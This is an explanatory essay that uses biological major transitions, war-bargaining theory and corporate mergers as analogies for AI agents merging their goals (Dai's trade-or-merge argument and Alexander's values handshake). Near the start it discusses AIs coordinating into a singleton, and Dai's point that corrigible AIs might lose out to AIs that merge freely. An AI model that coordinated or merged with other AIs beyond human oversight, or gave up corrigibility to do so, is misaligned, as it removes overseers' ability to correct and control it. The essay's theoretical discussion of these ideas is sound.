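# Biological transitions, political unions and corporate mergers as analogies for merging AI agents

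## What it would mean for AI agents to merge

In a merger of AI agents, two or more agents with different goals would stop acting separately and leave behind one agent that serves a mixture of those goals. In the usual version, the original agents jointly build a successor, satisfy themselves about what it will do, and hand over everything they control. Because the idea is theoretical, people judge it by comparing it to older cases in which separate parties became one, such as cells in a body, microbes living inside other cells, kingdoms under a single crown, federations, and merged companies.

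### Agents, goals and unions

One definition of "agent" is broad enough to cover all of these. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) define agents by behaviour alone. A thing is an agent if, whatever the rest of the system does, it responds in the way that scores best by some utility function. A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, so having a goal means acting to make that number large. They point out that if the rule gives every outcome the same number, anything qualifies, because no response is worse than any other. So they reserve a separate label for the more interesting agents, whose behaviour changes with their circumstances.

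Jørgensen and colleagues treat groups the same way. They count a group as a collective agent when its behavior can be predicted by assuming that its joint actions are rational and goal-directed. The members need not share the group's goal. Their example is the actor-critic system, a common machine learning design in which one component picks actions and another predicts how much reward those actions will earn. The actor tries to maximize the predicted reward, and the critic tries only to predict accurately. Together they behave like a single agent pursuing the reward itself, though neither component has that goal.

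A *union* is any lasting joining of previously separate parties, whether cells, states, firms or AI agents. A *merger* is a union in which the parties no longer act separately. Two states with a permanent joint military command have a union, but each can still recall its own troops, so they have not merged. *Exit* happens when a part leaves a union and carries on alone, and how much this harms the part depends on what it loses by leaving.

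### Dai's argument: trade or merge

Two corporations that want to cooperate can trade with each other or they can merge, wrote the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a short message to a mailing list on advanced AI. Each choice has its own overhead. Trading partners must bargain, they must enforce their contracts, and they miss some good deals because each side knows things that the other doesn't. Economists call these transaction costs. Merging avoids some of them but raises agency costs, the losses that arise when someone acts for another but has different aims and cannot be fully watched. (Where the balance falls for real companies is the subject of the theory of the firm.)

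Dai argued that two AIs face the same choice between trading and merging, but that the costs differ. By "merging" Dai meant something like creating a third AI that tries to optimize a weighted average of the two original utility functions, then transferring all information and physical assets to it. Trade between AIs still carries the old transaction costs, but the merged AI has no staff with private ambitions, so it avoids ongoing agency costs. The two originals only need to verify, during the initial construction, that the new AI will try to optimize the agreed function.

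If all that is right, any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton, a single agent with no rivals, simply to get the most out of cooperation.

Much depends on whether the parties can check the new AI. Dai remarked in a parenthesis that verifying a new AI "seems much easier" than establishing what source code an existing AI is running. Dai presumably meant that both parties can watch every step of the new AI's construction, whereas an existing agent can show one program and run another. The claim is plausible, but Dai assumed it without argument.

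Dai also considered minds that cannot merge in this way but can modify themselves. A group of them could agree that each will rewrite itself to maximize the same combined function. This should work just as well if someone, perhaps a trusted third party, can verify and enforce the agreement. But Dai noted that once only two blocs remain, they have no third party left to trust, so the process may stop just short of a singleton.

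Eleven years later, Dai (2019) suggested in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* that AIs able to combine their utility functions would need no laws to keep the peace among themselves, which undercuts the economist Robin Hanson's hope that such laws would protect people too. The post also raised a difficulty for AI safety. A corrigible AI, meaning one that lets humans shut it down or change it, could apparently not merge with an AI that is not corrigible, or not in the same way, and might then lose out to AIs that merge freely. In a follow-up, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), Dai described an easier route to coordination, in which copies of one AI, all aligned to a single person, take over large parts of an economy. These copies share the same goals from the start, so they don't need to combine them.

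### The values handshake

The usual name for such a merger, "values handshake", comes from *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, a story that the blogger Scott Alexander reposted in 2017, about five years after writing it. In the story, a newly built superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) reasons about how to deal with older and stronger ones. It learns that some pairs perform a values handshake, in which both adopt "the vector average of their two previous value systems".

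A fuller version appears in Alexander's essay *The Hour I First Believed*, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2018) carried that April and the reference entry *Values handshakes* quotes at length. In it, humans have built an AI whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, aliens have built one whose goal is to make thumbtacks, and the two meet. War is unattractive because the loser gets nothing, both sides waste resources on weapons, the winner may end up too weak to face a third party, and a losing superintelligence might destroy everything as a strategy. They could divide the universe instead. If both agree that the paperclip AI would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war, they could also rewrite themselves as one agent that pursues paperclips and thumbtacks "in a 60-40 mix".

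A *value handshake* is a proposed deal in which AI agents with different goals agree to pursue a weighted combination of those goals. The term is still in use. A speaker in *2025 10 20 conversation with plex* (2025) described the ruling machines of Iain M. Banks's Culture novels as having "something like a value handshake or merged values".

### What a merged agent gains

Alexander preferred the handshake to a partition mainly because some resources suit paperclips and others suit thumbtacks. Suppose there are 100 iron deposits and 100 brass deposits. An iron deposit yields 3 tons of paperclips or 1 ton of thumbtacks, and a brass deposit yields 1 ton of paperclips or 3 tons of thumbtacks.

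Suppose the agents divide the deposits 60-40 and work separately. The paperclip agent, with 60 of each kind, makes 60 × 3 + 60 × 1 = 240 tons of paperclips. The thumbtack agent makes 40 × 1 + 40 × 3 = 160 tons of thumbtacks. A merged agent would instead maximize 0.6 × paperclips + 0.4 × thumbtacks. It would value an iron deposit at 1.8 if used for paperclips and 0.4 if used for thumbtacks, and a brass deposit at 0.6 for paperclips and 1.2 for thumbtacks. It would therefore use all the iron for paperclips and all the brass for thumbtacks, making 300 tons of each, which is more of both products than the separate agents made.

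The agents could reach the same result by trading. The paperclip agent could swap its 60 brass deposits for the other's 40 iron ones, and each would then make its 300 tons. Merging avoids haggling over the rate of exchange, the chance that one side lies about what its deposits yield, the risk that one side delivers and the other doesn't, and the need to repeat all this whenever someone finds a new deposit.

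The gain also depends on each party's holdings being useful to the other. *Increasing Value of Information Implies Separable Utility* (2025) defines the "fusion" of two decision-makers as a single decision-maker who chooses one option from each of their lists and whose utility is the sum of theirs. If each utility depends only on the choice from its own list, the best pair of choices is the one the two would have made separately, so fusing them achieves nothing.

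A "60-40 mix" of goals does not guarantee a 60-40 split of output. With weights of 80-20, for example, a brass deposit is worth 0.8 as paperclips and 0.6 as thumbtacks, so the merged agent makes 400 tons of paperclips and no thumbtacks. A thumbtack agent that accepted a fifth of the weight would have done better with a fifth of the deposits, which would have given it 80 tons. The parties therefore have to bargain over what the weights will lead to, which requires knowing a good deal about the resources in advance.

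The standard justification for using a weighted sum is a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better for one party without doing worse for another. When the parties hold the same beliefs, a Pareto-optimal policy maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. Critch and Russell (2017) proved in *Servant of Many Masters* that this result fails when the parties' beliefs differ. An earlier paper, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), sets up the same problem under the heading "Two agents building a third", with the parties bargaining over how far the machine will serve each of them.

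Critch and Russell give an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will look at a cake and then divide it. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it is green. An even split gives each of them 20. But if the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet. A robot cannot carry out the bet if it keeps fixed weights on Alice's and Bob's values and maximizes the weighted sum after seeing the cake. Instead, it should start with equal weights and multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to the color it sees. If the cake is red, the weights become 9 to 1 in Alice's favor and she gets the whole cake.

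This result applies to Dai's proposal, in which the merged AI would average the parties' beliefs as well as their utilities. With equal weights, such an AI would split the cake and leave both owners at 20. Agents with different beliefs therefore need a more careful contract to merge than the one in Dai's 2008 message, though the result doesn't rule one out.

### The commitment problem

If fighting is so wasteful, it is puzzling that humans, who can also divide things up, still fight. The political scientist James Fearon made this puzzle precise in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Two players can share $100 if they agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance at the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each player, so both do better with any split from $31-$69 to $69-$31. More generally, suppose one side would win with probability *p*, and fighting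 would cost that side *c*₁ and the other side *c*₂, as fractions of the prize. Both sides then prefer peace whenever the first side gets a share between *p* − *c*₁ and *p* + *c*₂.

Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational states might still fight. One is that they have private information and a motive to lie about it. The other is the *commitment problem*, in which a deal that would benefit all parties fails because one of them could later gain by breaking it and nothing would prevent that.

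A comment under Dai's 2019 post gives an example in which two countries, A and B, both know that A would conquer B with probability 0.9 and that a war would cost each side $1 trillion. They could roll a ten-sided die instead, with A taking over B on nine of the ten faces, and save the money. But if A loses the roll, nothing stops it from attacking anyway. B's chance of being conquered is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, which is worse than if it had never agreed to roll. To fill in the example, suppose B's territory is worth $20 trillion to each side. The expected results, in trillions of dollars, are as follows.

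| What happens | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| They fight at once | 17 | 1 |
| They roll, and both accept the result | 18 | 2 |
| They roll, and A attacks if it loses | 19.7 | 0.1 |

Both sides prefer an honest roll to a war. But B can see that A will not keep to an honest roll, so B fights. Paying B to surrender also fails, because A can seize the payment once it has taken over.

Powell (2006) uses the same reasoning in *War as a Commitment Problem*, which shows that both sides in any costly war would prefer a costless lottery with the same odds, even when they are fighting over something they cannot divide. But they lack a way to bind themselves to the result. The economists Baliga and Sjostrom likewise describe peace agreements as incomplete contracts that are hard to enforce.

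Powell also found that the problem becomes acute when power shifts quickly. A party that is weak now but expects to become strong has to appease its rival with promises about the future, which it will have no reason to keep once it is strong. In the simplest version of the model, where both sides care a great deal about the future and a war destroys a tenth of the territory, the declining side prefers to fight now if it expects its rival's chance of winning to rise by more than about 11 percentage points.

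A merger of the kind Dai described would avoid these problems without an enforcer. After the handover, A and B no longer exist as separate agents, so A cannot attack B and a later shift in power cannot favour either of them. The danger is instead in the handover, when each party must be sure of what it is helping to build.

### Arguing from past unions

Cells, kingdoms and companies have never been able to use Dai's method. When they joined by other means, the parts usually survived inside the whole and might later leave it. Their unions can still serve as evidence. The argument from analogy is that some past union lasted because a condition C held, so an AI merger would last if C held for it.

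The analogy depends mostly on the claim that a union lasted because it had C. A union may have had C but lasted for some other reason, so failed unions matter as much as successful ones. A union that had C and broke up counts against the claim, as does one that lacked C and lasted. C also has to be something that an AI merger could have. If a union lasted only because its parts could not survive alone, it is little help in judging agents that could. The sections on biology, states and firms discuss what C might be.

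## How groups of organisms became single individuals

A human body is a union of cells whose distant ancestors lived alone, and each of those cells descends from an even older union between two kinds of microbe. Biologists call such events major transitions. In *The major evolutionary transitions*, Szathmáry and Maynard Smith (1995) proposed that a series of them explains why some lineages became so complex, and described them as changes in how living things store and pass on information. In a book published the same year, they added a description more relevant to unions, that after a major transition, formerly independent units reproduce only as parts of a larger individual.

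West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, also require that the group contain so little conflict that biologists can treat it as one organism with one set of interests. They don't count groups that meet only half of this definition as completed transitions. Social aphids have negligible conflict, but their breeding females can reproduce without the soldiers that defend them. *Melipona* bees depend on one another, but 5 to 14 percent of individuals compete to become queens, far more than a colony can use.

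It also matters whether the parts were related to begin with. Queller, in *Liberté, egalité, fraternité*, separates *fraternal transitions*, which join relatives, from *egalitarian transitions*, which join non-relatives. Cells of one body and insects of one colony are relatives. They gain at first from being in a larger group and divide up the work later, and kinship limits their conflicts. A host cell and the bacteria that became its mitochondria (the parts of the cell that supply its energy) were not relatives. Such partners gain from the start because each can do something the other cannot, but something other than kinship has to limit their conflicts. Queller proposes mutual dependence, and Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, proposes fairness in reproduction.

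### Hamilton's rule

Most cells in an animal's body die without passing anything on to the next generation. A gene that makes its bearer give up reproduction ought to disappear, so biologists needed to explain why bodies exist at all. The standard explanation is a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. A gene for helping spreads if

*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, and *b* is the number the recipient gains. Relatedness, *r*, measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the helper's genes. It is 1 between clones, 0.5 between full siblings, and 0 between strangers.

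Suppose a cell could either leave the group and produce 100 descendants, or stay and do sterile work that lets the group's reproductive cells produce 110 more descendants than they otherwise would. If the cells are clones, relatedness times benefit (*rb*) is 1 × 110 = 110, which exceeds 100, so sterility spreads. Even if the help produced only 100 extra descendants, the cell's genes would lose nothing, because the same number of copies would reach the next generation. If the cells are unrelated, *rb* is 0 and selection favors leaving. At a relatedness of 0.5, *rb* is 55, and the help would have to produce more than 200 extra descendants for sterility to spread.

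(Biologists often write that cells and insects "choose" or "prefer" things. This is shorthand for which gene variants would spread.)

A large enough benefit can make up for low relatedness in Hamilton's rule, but it does not remove the conflict between group members. Suppose two unrelated clones each make up half of a group, so that average relatedness is 0.5, and each sterile cell now adds 300 descendants. Helping satisfies Hamilton's rule, because 0.5 × 300 is 150, which is more than the 100 descendants a sterile cell gives up. But each clone would do better still if the other supplied all the sterile cells. West and colleagues therefore argue that satisfying Hamilton's rule is not enough for a major transition, and that a greater benefit from cooperation cannot substitute for shared interests.

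Insects reproduce sexually, so a worker is related to its own offspring by only 0.5. The rule must then include relatedness on both sides, and helping spreads if *b* × *r*(siblings) > *c* × *r*(offspring). If the queen mates with one male for life, the worker is also related to its siblings by 0.5. The two values cancel, so the worker need only raise slightly more siblings than it could have raised offspring. If every sibling had a different father, relatedness to siblings would fall to 0.25, and the worker would have to raise more than twice as many siblings as offspring.

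The evolutionary record fits this well. According to West and colleagues, bodies whose cells cannot live apart have evolved only where daughter cells stayed together after dividing, which makes the group a clone. Insect colonies with permanent workers have evolved only where offspring stayed to help parents that were monogamous for life or reproduced asexually.

### The bottleneck and vertical transmission

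A clone does not stay perfectly uniform, because cells mutate as they divide. Some mutations produce a "cheater", a cell that benefits from the group without doing its share of the work. Most animals and plants deal with this by starting each new body from a single cell. Jahan, Larsen and colleagues (2022), in *Group Maintenance in Aggregative Multicellularity*, explain why this single-cell bottleneck works. A mutant cell that does no work for the body but supplies more than its share of the eggs prospers for one generation at the expense of normal cells. But an egg that carries the mutation grows into a body made entirely of cheaters, which does badly because it has no normal cells to exploit. If each new body started from a handful of mixed cells instead, the cheaters would always have normal cells to live off.

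Partners of different species can't become kin, but inheritance can still align their interests. A symbiont is an organism that lives in or on another, its host. In *vertical transmission*, the host passes its symbionts to its offspring, as aphids do with the *Buchnera* bacteria in their cells. In *horizontal transmission*, each new host picks up its symbionts from the surroundings. Symbionts transmitted only vertically can spread only when their host has more offspring, so harming the host harms them too.

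This works fully only if the symbionts in each host are also clones of one another. A mixed population could still compete inside the host for places in its eggs, even if that left the host with fewer offspring. West and colleagues cite evidence that, in a range of bacterial lineages, the change from parasite to helpful partner coincided with the loss of horizontal transmission. They also acknowledge that there is no formal theory of what removes conflict in transitions that join different species. The case for vertical transmission is therefore good but less developed than the case for kinship.

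### Formation, maintenance and transformation

The biologist Andrew Bourke divided each transition into three stages in a 2011 book and restated them in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (Bourke, 2023). Separate individuals form a group, something keeps the group stable, and the simple group then turns into a complex one whose members specialize. Szathmáry adopted the scheme and applied it to multicellular bodies. Cells first stuck together because larger clumps had an advantage. Controls on cell division then kept the clumps stable. In the last stage, most cells became sterile, and a separate line of cells, set aside early in life, produced the eggs and sperm.

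Bees, ants and wasps show why the middle stage needs its own explanation. Their males develop from unfertilized eggs, so a worker that has never mated can still produce sons. The worker and the queen are each more closely related to their own sons than to the other's, so their interests conflict. In many species the workers destroy one another's eggs, which biologists call worker policing. Among honeybees, policing is so effective that a worker gains little by trying to reproduce.

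Bourke argues that such controls can reinforce themselves. A colony that wastes less on conflict produces more and grows larger. In a larger colony, each worker has a smaller chance of replacing the queen, so it has less to gain from keeping the ability to breed, and conflict falls further. Workers and queens can then become more and more different.

The condition that starts a union may differ from the one that later holds it together. Queens of some social insects mate with several males, which lowers the relatedness among their workers, but their colonies survive. West and colleagues note that mating with several males evolved only after colony life had become fixed. Much less is known about how members lose the ability to live alone. West and colleagues suppose that specialization becomes so efficient that unused abilities disappear, but they found almost no research on why particular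 abilities were lost.

### Boomsma and Bourke on conflict at the origin

In the 2022 book *Domains and Major Transitions of Social Evolution*, the biologist Jacobus Boomsma argued that conflict played almost no part when major transitions began, and that policing and similar controls were later refinements. Boomsma places the origin of an insect transition at the point where workers become physically committed to their role before adulthood and can no longer mate. In Boomsma's account, this happens only in groups that were already closed, meaning that no new genes enter after a founding pair has committed for life. A worker in such a family is as closely related to its siblings as to its own offspring, so there is nothing to fight over. If helping is also the more productive option for many generations, whole cohorts of helpers become permanent workers together. Open societies, whose members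 can mate with outsiders, are a separate branch of social life and never become organisms.

In a 2023 reply, Bourke accepts the argument for bodies. The first multicellular groups were small clones, so their cells had identical interests and no conflict to resolve, though earlier conflicts, such as those among genes within a cell, had to be under control already. But Bourke denies that the same holds for insect families, because a future worker faces other choices besides whether to help. For a family with one queen and one father, the table gives each party's relatedness to the young it would give up and to those it would get instead.

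| Choice | Whose interests | Gives up | Gets instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay and help rather than leave and breed | The worker | Own offspring, 0.5 | Siblings, 0.5 |
| Develop as a worker rather than a queen | The larva | Own offspring, 0.5 | Nieces and nephews, 0.25 |
| Replace the old queen | The worker that replaces it | Siblings, 0.5 | Own offspring, 0.5 |
| Replace the old queen | The old queen | Offspring, 0.5 | Grandchildren, 0.25 |
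| Replace the old queen | The other workers | Siblings, 0.5 | Nieces and nephews, 0.25 |

In ants, bees and wasps, the figure for nieces and nephews can be 0.375 because of the way males develop, but this is still below 0.5. In a clone, every number in the table would be 1. Boomsma's argument depends on the top row, where the two values match. But a larva would rather become a queen than let a sister do so, and this conflict occurs in *Melipona* bees. When a worker replaces the queen, that worker loses nothing in relatedness, but everyone else in the colony does. Bourke thinks this conflict was probably sharpest at the beginning, since in a small colony the queen is less likely to outlive its workers and each worker has fewer rivals for the position. Workers would then have had good reason to keep the ability to mate.

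A worker can replace the queen in this way only if it can mate with an outsider, so it matters whether the ancestral groups were closed. Family trees of living species give some support to Boomsma's claim that colonies with permanent workers did not descend from open societies. Bourke points out that workers of bumblebees and some wasps still have the organ that stores sperm, and that ant workers have rarely lost their ovaries. This fits a gradual loss of fertility better than a sudden one, though it doesn't show that the ancestors of these workers ever mated. If workers gradually lost the ability to mate, closure could be a result of the transition instead of its starting point.

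Boomsma also holds that conflict inside a closed colony affects only how the colony divides its resources, for instance between male and female offspring, and not how well it acquires them. Bourke answers that every larva that develops as a queen means one fewer worker, and in some species the workers kill the queen.

A mathematical model in *The geometry of evolutionary conflict* (Rautiala and Gardner, 2023) leads to a similar conclusion. It treats an organism's traits as a point in space and has two parties, each with a different best point, control different mutations. A mutation spreads if it moves the organism closer to the best point of the party that controls it. Because each mutation changes several traits at once, a disagreement about only one trait also keeps pushing the undisputed traits away from the values both parties favor. If there are two or more traits, the parties have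 equal power and all mutations are equally likely, the organism ends up on average further from each party's best point than those points are from each other. Either party would do better in the long run by giving in completely, but would be worse off at the next step. This resembles the commitment problem, except that the parties cannot make promises. If each mutation affects only one trait, the damage is confined to the disputed trait.

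Boomsma and Bourke agree that shared interests made the first bodies possible. They disagree about whether a group that starts with real conflicts can become a single organism by controlling them. Bourke argues that it can, which is plausible, particularly for insects, but the evidence about the earliest insect colonies is indirect.

### Slime moulds: cells that gather from different places

The slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* forms a body from many separate cells instead of growing it from one. Its amoebae live separately in the soil and eat bacteria. When food runs out, they release a chemical signal and gather, about 10,000 at a time, into a slug a few millimetres long. The slug crawls toward heat and light, then stops and turns into a fruiting body, a ball of spores on a stalk. About 20 percent of the cells die to form the stalk, and the rest become spores that can start new lives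 elsewhere.

Gathering into a fruiting body is not a major transition under West and colleagues' definition. The amoebae can live and divide for many generations without forming one, so they lose little by leaving the group except in a famine. Gathering also lets unrelated amoebae into the same body, where a clone can cheat by supplying more than its share of spores and less than its share of stalk.

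Wild fruiting bodies contain few unrelated amoebae. Jahan and colleagues report relatedness between 0.86 and 0.97 within them. Much of this relatedness comes from geography, since an amoeba's neighbours are mostly its own clone. In the laboratory, a gap of a couple of millimetres between founding spores is enough to produce patches of close relatives. Amoebae also carry surface proteins that stick best to matching ones, but in this species the cells sort themselves only loosely.

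Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues tested what happens without this protection in *High relatedness is necessary and sufficient* (*Science*, 2011). They started 24 separate lines from a single clone. In each round they spread a million spores on a plate, let the amoebae feed and form fruiting bodies, then collected the spores, mixed them thoroughly, and plated a million again. The mixing placed any new cheater among cells that lacked its mutation. After 31 rounds, or about 290 cell generations, they mixed the evolved lines with their ancestor to see which contributed more spores.

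Walker, Sherpa and colleagues (2023) report in *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG* that 19 of the 24 lines had evolved to cheat the ancestor. Strassmann and Queller, two of the original researchers, give the number as 18 in their lecture slides, *Challenges in multicellularity solvable with studies of social amoebae*. On average, 31 percent of the clones in a line could no longer form fruiting bodies by themselves, and in the worst line 69 percent could not. These clones were obligate cheaters, which depend on others to build the stalk. Spore production fell rapidly as their share of a mixture rose.

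The other half of the study tested whether a single-cell bottleneck would stop such mutants. The researchers grew 90 lines and repeatedly restarted each from a single random amoeba, so that selection could not weed out harmful mutations. Washington University in St. Louis' *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds* (2011) reports that no line lost the ability to fruit in almost a thousand generations. With no losses in roughly 90,000 chances, the rate of such mutations is below about 1 in 30,000 per generation, at 95 percent confidence. From their own estimate of the rate, the researchers calculated that even a colony with as many cells as a blue whale could grow from one amoeba without cheaters ruining it.

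The low-relatedness result was observed directly, but the protection from high relatedness was partly calculated from the mutation rate. In *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016) directly compared low and high relatedness in a fungus by evolving one variant that could fuse with other individuals and one that could not. Cooperation stayed high in the variant that could not fuse, while spore yield in the other fell to about a third of its starting level on average.

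The non-fruiting mutants' advantage in the original experiment most likely came from cheating rather than from feeding better. When Walker and colleagues evolved amoebae under conditions that prevented the multicellular stage altogether, non-fruiting mutants barely increased. Sequencing the original lines also revealed single-letter mutations in 29 genes. Twenty-eight of them had one mutation each and the gene *grlG* had ten, which suggests that selection repeatedly favoured damage to it.

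The Washington University researchers have found no obligate cheaters among more than 2,000 wild clones, but milder conflict probably does occur in nature. *Reduced social function in experimentally evolved Dictyostelium discoideum* (2023) reports that lines became worse at competing within mixed groups when they no longer faced such competition, which suggests that wild amoebae need this ability.

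Strassmann and Queller observe that these slime moulds are as old as the animals but have changed far less in form, and ask whether the missing bottleneck is the reason. It may be, but slime moulds also lack mutual dependence, so we cannot tell from them which absence kept them simple.

### Groups that stop partway

Many groups, such as slime moulds, look like half-finished organisms. Wilmsen and Kost (2026), in *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, sort such cases into six types by whether a thing works as one body and whether it evolves as one line of descent. A mule has a working body but no descendants (type I), a virus has descendants but needs another organism's body (type II), and a free-living bacterium has both a working body and descendants (type III).

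The remaining types are groups. In type IV, the members stay together but could each survive and reproduce alone, like the four cells in a colony of the green alga *Tetrabaena*. In type V, the members work as one body but keep separate lines of descent. In a slime mould slug, for example, the cells do different jobs, but the next slug may form from a different mixture of cells. Only type VI, in which the members share both a body and a line of descent, is a completed major transition. Examples include an animal, a honeybee colony, and an aphid with its inherited bacteria.

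A species can move between types within one life cycle. Slime mould cells start as independent organisms, gather into a loose group, become a slug, and later separate again. Some bacteria that cannot make all their own nutrients form clusters in which each supplies what the others lack. If the missing nutrients appear in the surroundings, the clusters may break up into cells that live alone. A union can therefore be tight, and even necessary to its members, but last only while outside conditions stay the same.

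Wilmsen and Kost suggest that strict vertical transmission turns a type V partnership into a type VI one. Without it, organisms that need each other can still change partners every generation, so selection does not act on the combination as a whole. Biologists can test for dependence by removing or swapping one partner and seeing whether the other suffers. They can test for a shared line of descent by comparing the family trees of host and symbiont, which should branch in the same pattern if the two have always been inherited together.

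Wilmsen and Kost found no group whose members share one line of descent but still have fully independent bodies. They take this as a hint that bodies always merge before lineages do, though they have not yet tested the idea.

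## Endosymbiosis: how one partner lost the ability to live alone

A mitochondrion cannot survive outside its cell, although its ancestors were free-living bacteria. More than 1.5 billion years ago, one of those bacteria entered another microbe and stayed there, and all animals, plants and fungi descend from the pair. Chloroplasts, which carry out photosynthesis in plants and algae, began similarly, when a cell took in a photosynthetic bacterium called a cyanobacterium. An organism that lives inside another's cells is called an *endosymbiont*, and one that has become a permanent part of the cell is called an *organelle*.

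Kinship cannot explain why these egalitarian transitions lasted. A large part of the answer is that the bacterium lost the ability to leave.

### From bacterium to organelle

A bacterium usually becomes an organelle by being engulfed by a host cell, dividing in step with it, losing some genes, transferring others to the host's nucleus (the compartment that holds most of a cell's DNA), and importing proteins that the host makes. The order varies, and at least one organelle seems to have formed without gene transfer.

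A bacterium can get inside another cell when the cell swallows it and fails to digest it, or when it invades as a parasite. Most such encounters probably don't lead to a lasting partnership. To persist, the bacterium has to reach the host's offspring, and it does this most reliably by dividing together with the host. *Angomonas deanei*, a single-celled organism that lives in the guts of insects, contains exactly one bacterium, which divides just before its host does. *Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles* (Sørensen, Stiller et al., 2024) describes host-made proteins that gather where this bacterium divides, which suggests that the host controls the timing.

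An inherited endosymbiont then begins to lose genes. It lives in a stable place with plenty of nutrients, so it can lose many of its genes without harm. Its populations are also small and isolated, so even harmful mutations can spread to every member by chance. *Nardonella*, a bacterium inside weevils, has only about 200 protein-coding genes left. It does little more than copy and read its own DNA and make tyrosine, which the weevil needs for its hard outer shell. It has even lost the gene for the last step in making tyrosine, and the weevil's own enzymes do that step.

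Importing proteins is harder, because bacteria cannot simply reverse the machinery they use to export them. Mitochondria and chloroplasts evolved elaborate channels through their membranes, and most proteins that pass through these channels carry a short stretch at one end that works as an address label. Sørensen and colleagues suggest that this might start with the host sending in a few proteins that affect the bacterium's growth. In their account, one of these proteins eventually can do the same job as one of the bacterium's own genes. That gene can then decay, which leaves the bacterium dependent on the import. Once a general address label has evolved, hundreds of other proteins can follow.

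This step greatly affects whether an endosymbiont can leave its host. One that takes only nutrients from the host could in theory live outside if someone supplied the right nutrients, but one that needs the host's proteins to copy its DNA or build its membranes could not.

### How genes move to the nucleus

Some genes that organelles have lost are now in the nucleus. In the plant *Arabidopsis*, about 18 percent of nuclear genes came from the cyanobacterium that became the chloroplast.

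A gene moves from an organelle to the nucleus in three steps. First, its DNA has to escape, probably when the organelle bursts. Heat can cause this, and so can the normal breakdown of chloroplasts in maturing pollen. Next, the DNA has to enter the nucleus. Finally, it has to become part of a chromosome. This can happen when both strands of a chromosome break, because the cell's repair machinery sometimes inserts stray DNA as it rejoins the ends.

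Most DNA that arrives this way does nothing. To replace the original, the new copy needs a switch that works in the nucleus, and its protein usually needs an address label to get it back into the organelle. If the new copy happens to acquire both, the cell has two working copies, and a mutation that breaks either one does no damage. But once the organelle's copy breaks, the cell cannot do without the nuclear one. Zhong, Kuijl-van den Berg and Chung (2026), in *Plastid genes in motion*, explain that this makes the replacement irreversible. Their example is *RPS16*, a gene for part of the machinery that builds proteins. In *Arabidopsis*, a nuclear gene has taken over its job, and the chloroplast's own copy is still read but no longer works.

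In *Suppression of plastid-to-nucleus gene transfer by DNA double-strand break repair*, Gonzalez-Duran, Kroop and colleagues (2025) measured how often chloroplast DNA moves to the nucleus in tobacco. They used plants whose chloroplasts carried a gene for resistance to the antibiotic kanamycin, with a switch that works only in the nucleus, so a cell could resist kanamycin only if the gene had moved there. In some of the plants, they also disabled one or the other of the two main systems that repair broken chromosomes. Seedlings that lacked both systems died. They kept 20,813 pieces of leaf, or about a billion cells, on kanamycin for around 120 days and watched for new shoots.

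Some of the shoots were no longer resistant when the researchers retested them, probably because the gene had reached the nucleus but had not joined a chromosome. Plants with normal and faulty DNA repair produced similar numbers of shoots in total, but the resistance lasted more often in plants with faulty repair. This suggests that DNA escapes and enters the nucleus fairly often and that integration is the step that limits transfer, because cells usually mend a chromosome break before stray DNA can get in.

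Transfers continued at a steady rate throughout the experiment. In one line with faulty repair, the rate was one transfer per 35 million cells per day, or about one per 600,000 cells over 60 days. An earlier experiment on plants with normal repair had found about one per 5 million cells over 60 days, though the two figures are not strictly comparable. Gonzalez-Duran and colleagues also fertilized ordinary plants with pollen from their own plants and screened 647,200 seedlings. Faulty repair raised the rate of transfer through pollen by 5 to 20 times.

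These rates measure the movement of DNA. Successful replacement of a chloroplast gene must be much rarer, because the resistance gene already had a nuclear switch and did not need to send a protein back to the chloroplast. Even so, about a third of the lines passed their resistance to fewer offspring than expected, mostly because the gene had disappeared again. The test could detect only pieces of DNA that included this one gene, so the total amount of DNA that moves is probably much larger.

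### Why organelles keep any genes

If DNA moves this often, it is odd that organelles have any genes left. Mitochondria have kept genes for at most 66 proteins and chloroplasts for at most 240, and different lineages have kept many of the same genes.

Many of the genes that remain are for hydrophobic proteins, which repel water and sit inside membranes. One explanation for why these genes stayed is that a cell may have trouble making such a protein outside the organelle and moving it in, or may deliver it to the wrong membrane. A second explanation, from the biochemist John Allen, is that each organelle needs its own genes to regulate itself. Photosynthesis passes electrons along a chain of protein complexes, and if one complex works too slowly, electrons leak out and damage the cell.

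*Why a Chloroplast Needs Its Own Genome Tethered to the Thylakoid Membrane* (Allen, 2026) describes a hypothetical cell that has 100 chloroplasts, with all their genes in the nucleus. If one chloroplast runs short of a certain complex, the cell can make more of the complex's proteins but can't send them only to that chloroplast. The other 99 then have too much, and correcting this creates new imbalances. A chloroplast with its own genes can fix the shortage by itself.

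Allen's theory has some experimental support. Pea chloroplasts isolated from the nucleus make different proteins depending on the state of their electron chain. This shows that chloroplasts regulate themselves, but not that they kept their genes for that reason. There is also some evidence that hydrophobicity is not an absolute barrier to moving a gene to the nucleus. The gene for D1, a hydrophobic photosynthesis protein, is in the chloroplast in every known plant and alga, but engineers have made plants that use a nuclear copy.

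Algae with a single chloroplast per cell have also kept their chloroplast genes, which Allen counts as evidence for the theory. But a cell with one chloroplast cannot deliver proteins to the wrong one, so the illustration doesn't explain these algae. A simpler possible explanation is that little DNA can escape, because bursting the only chloroplast would probably kill the cell.

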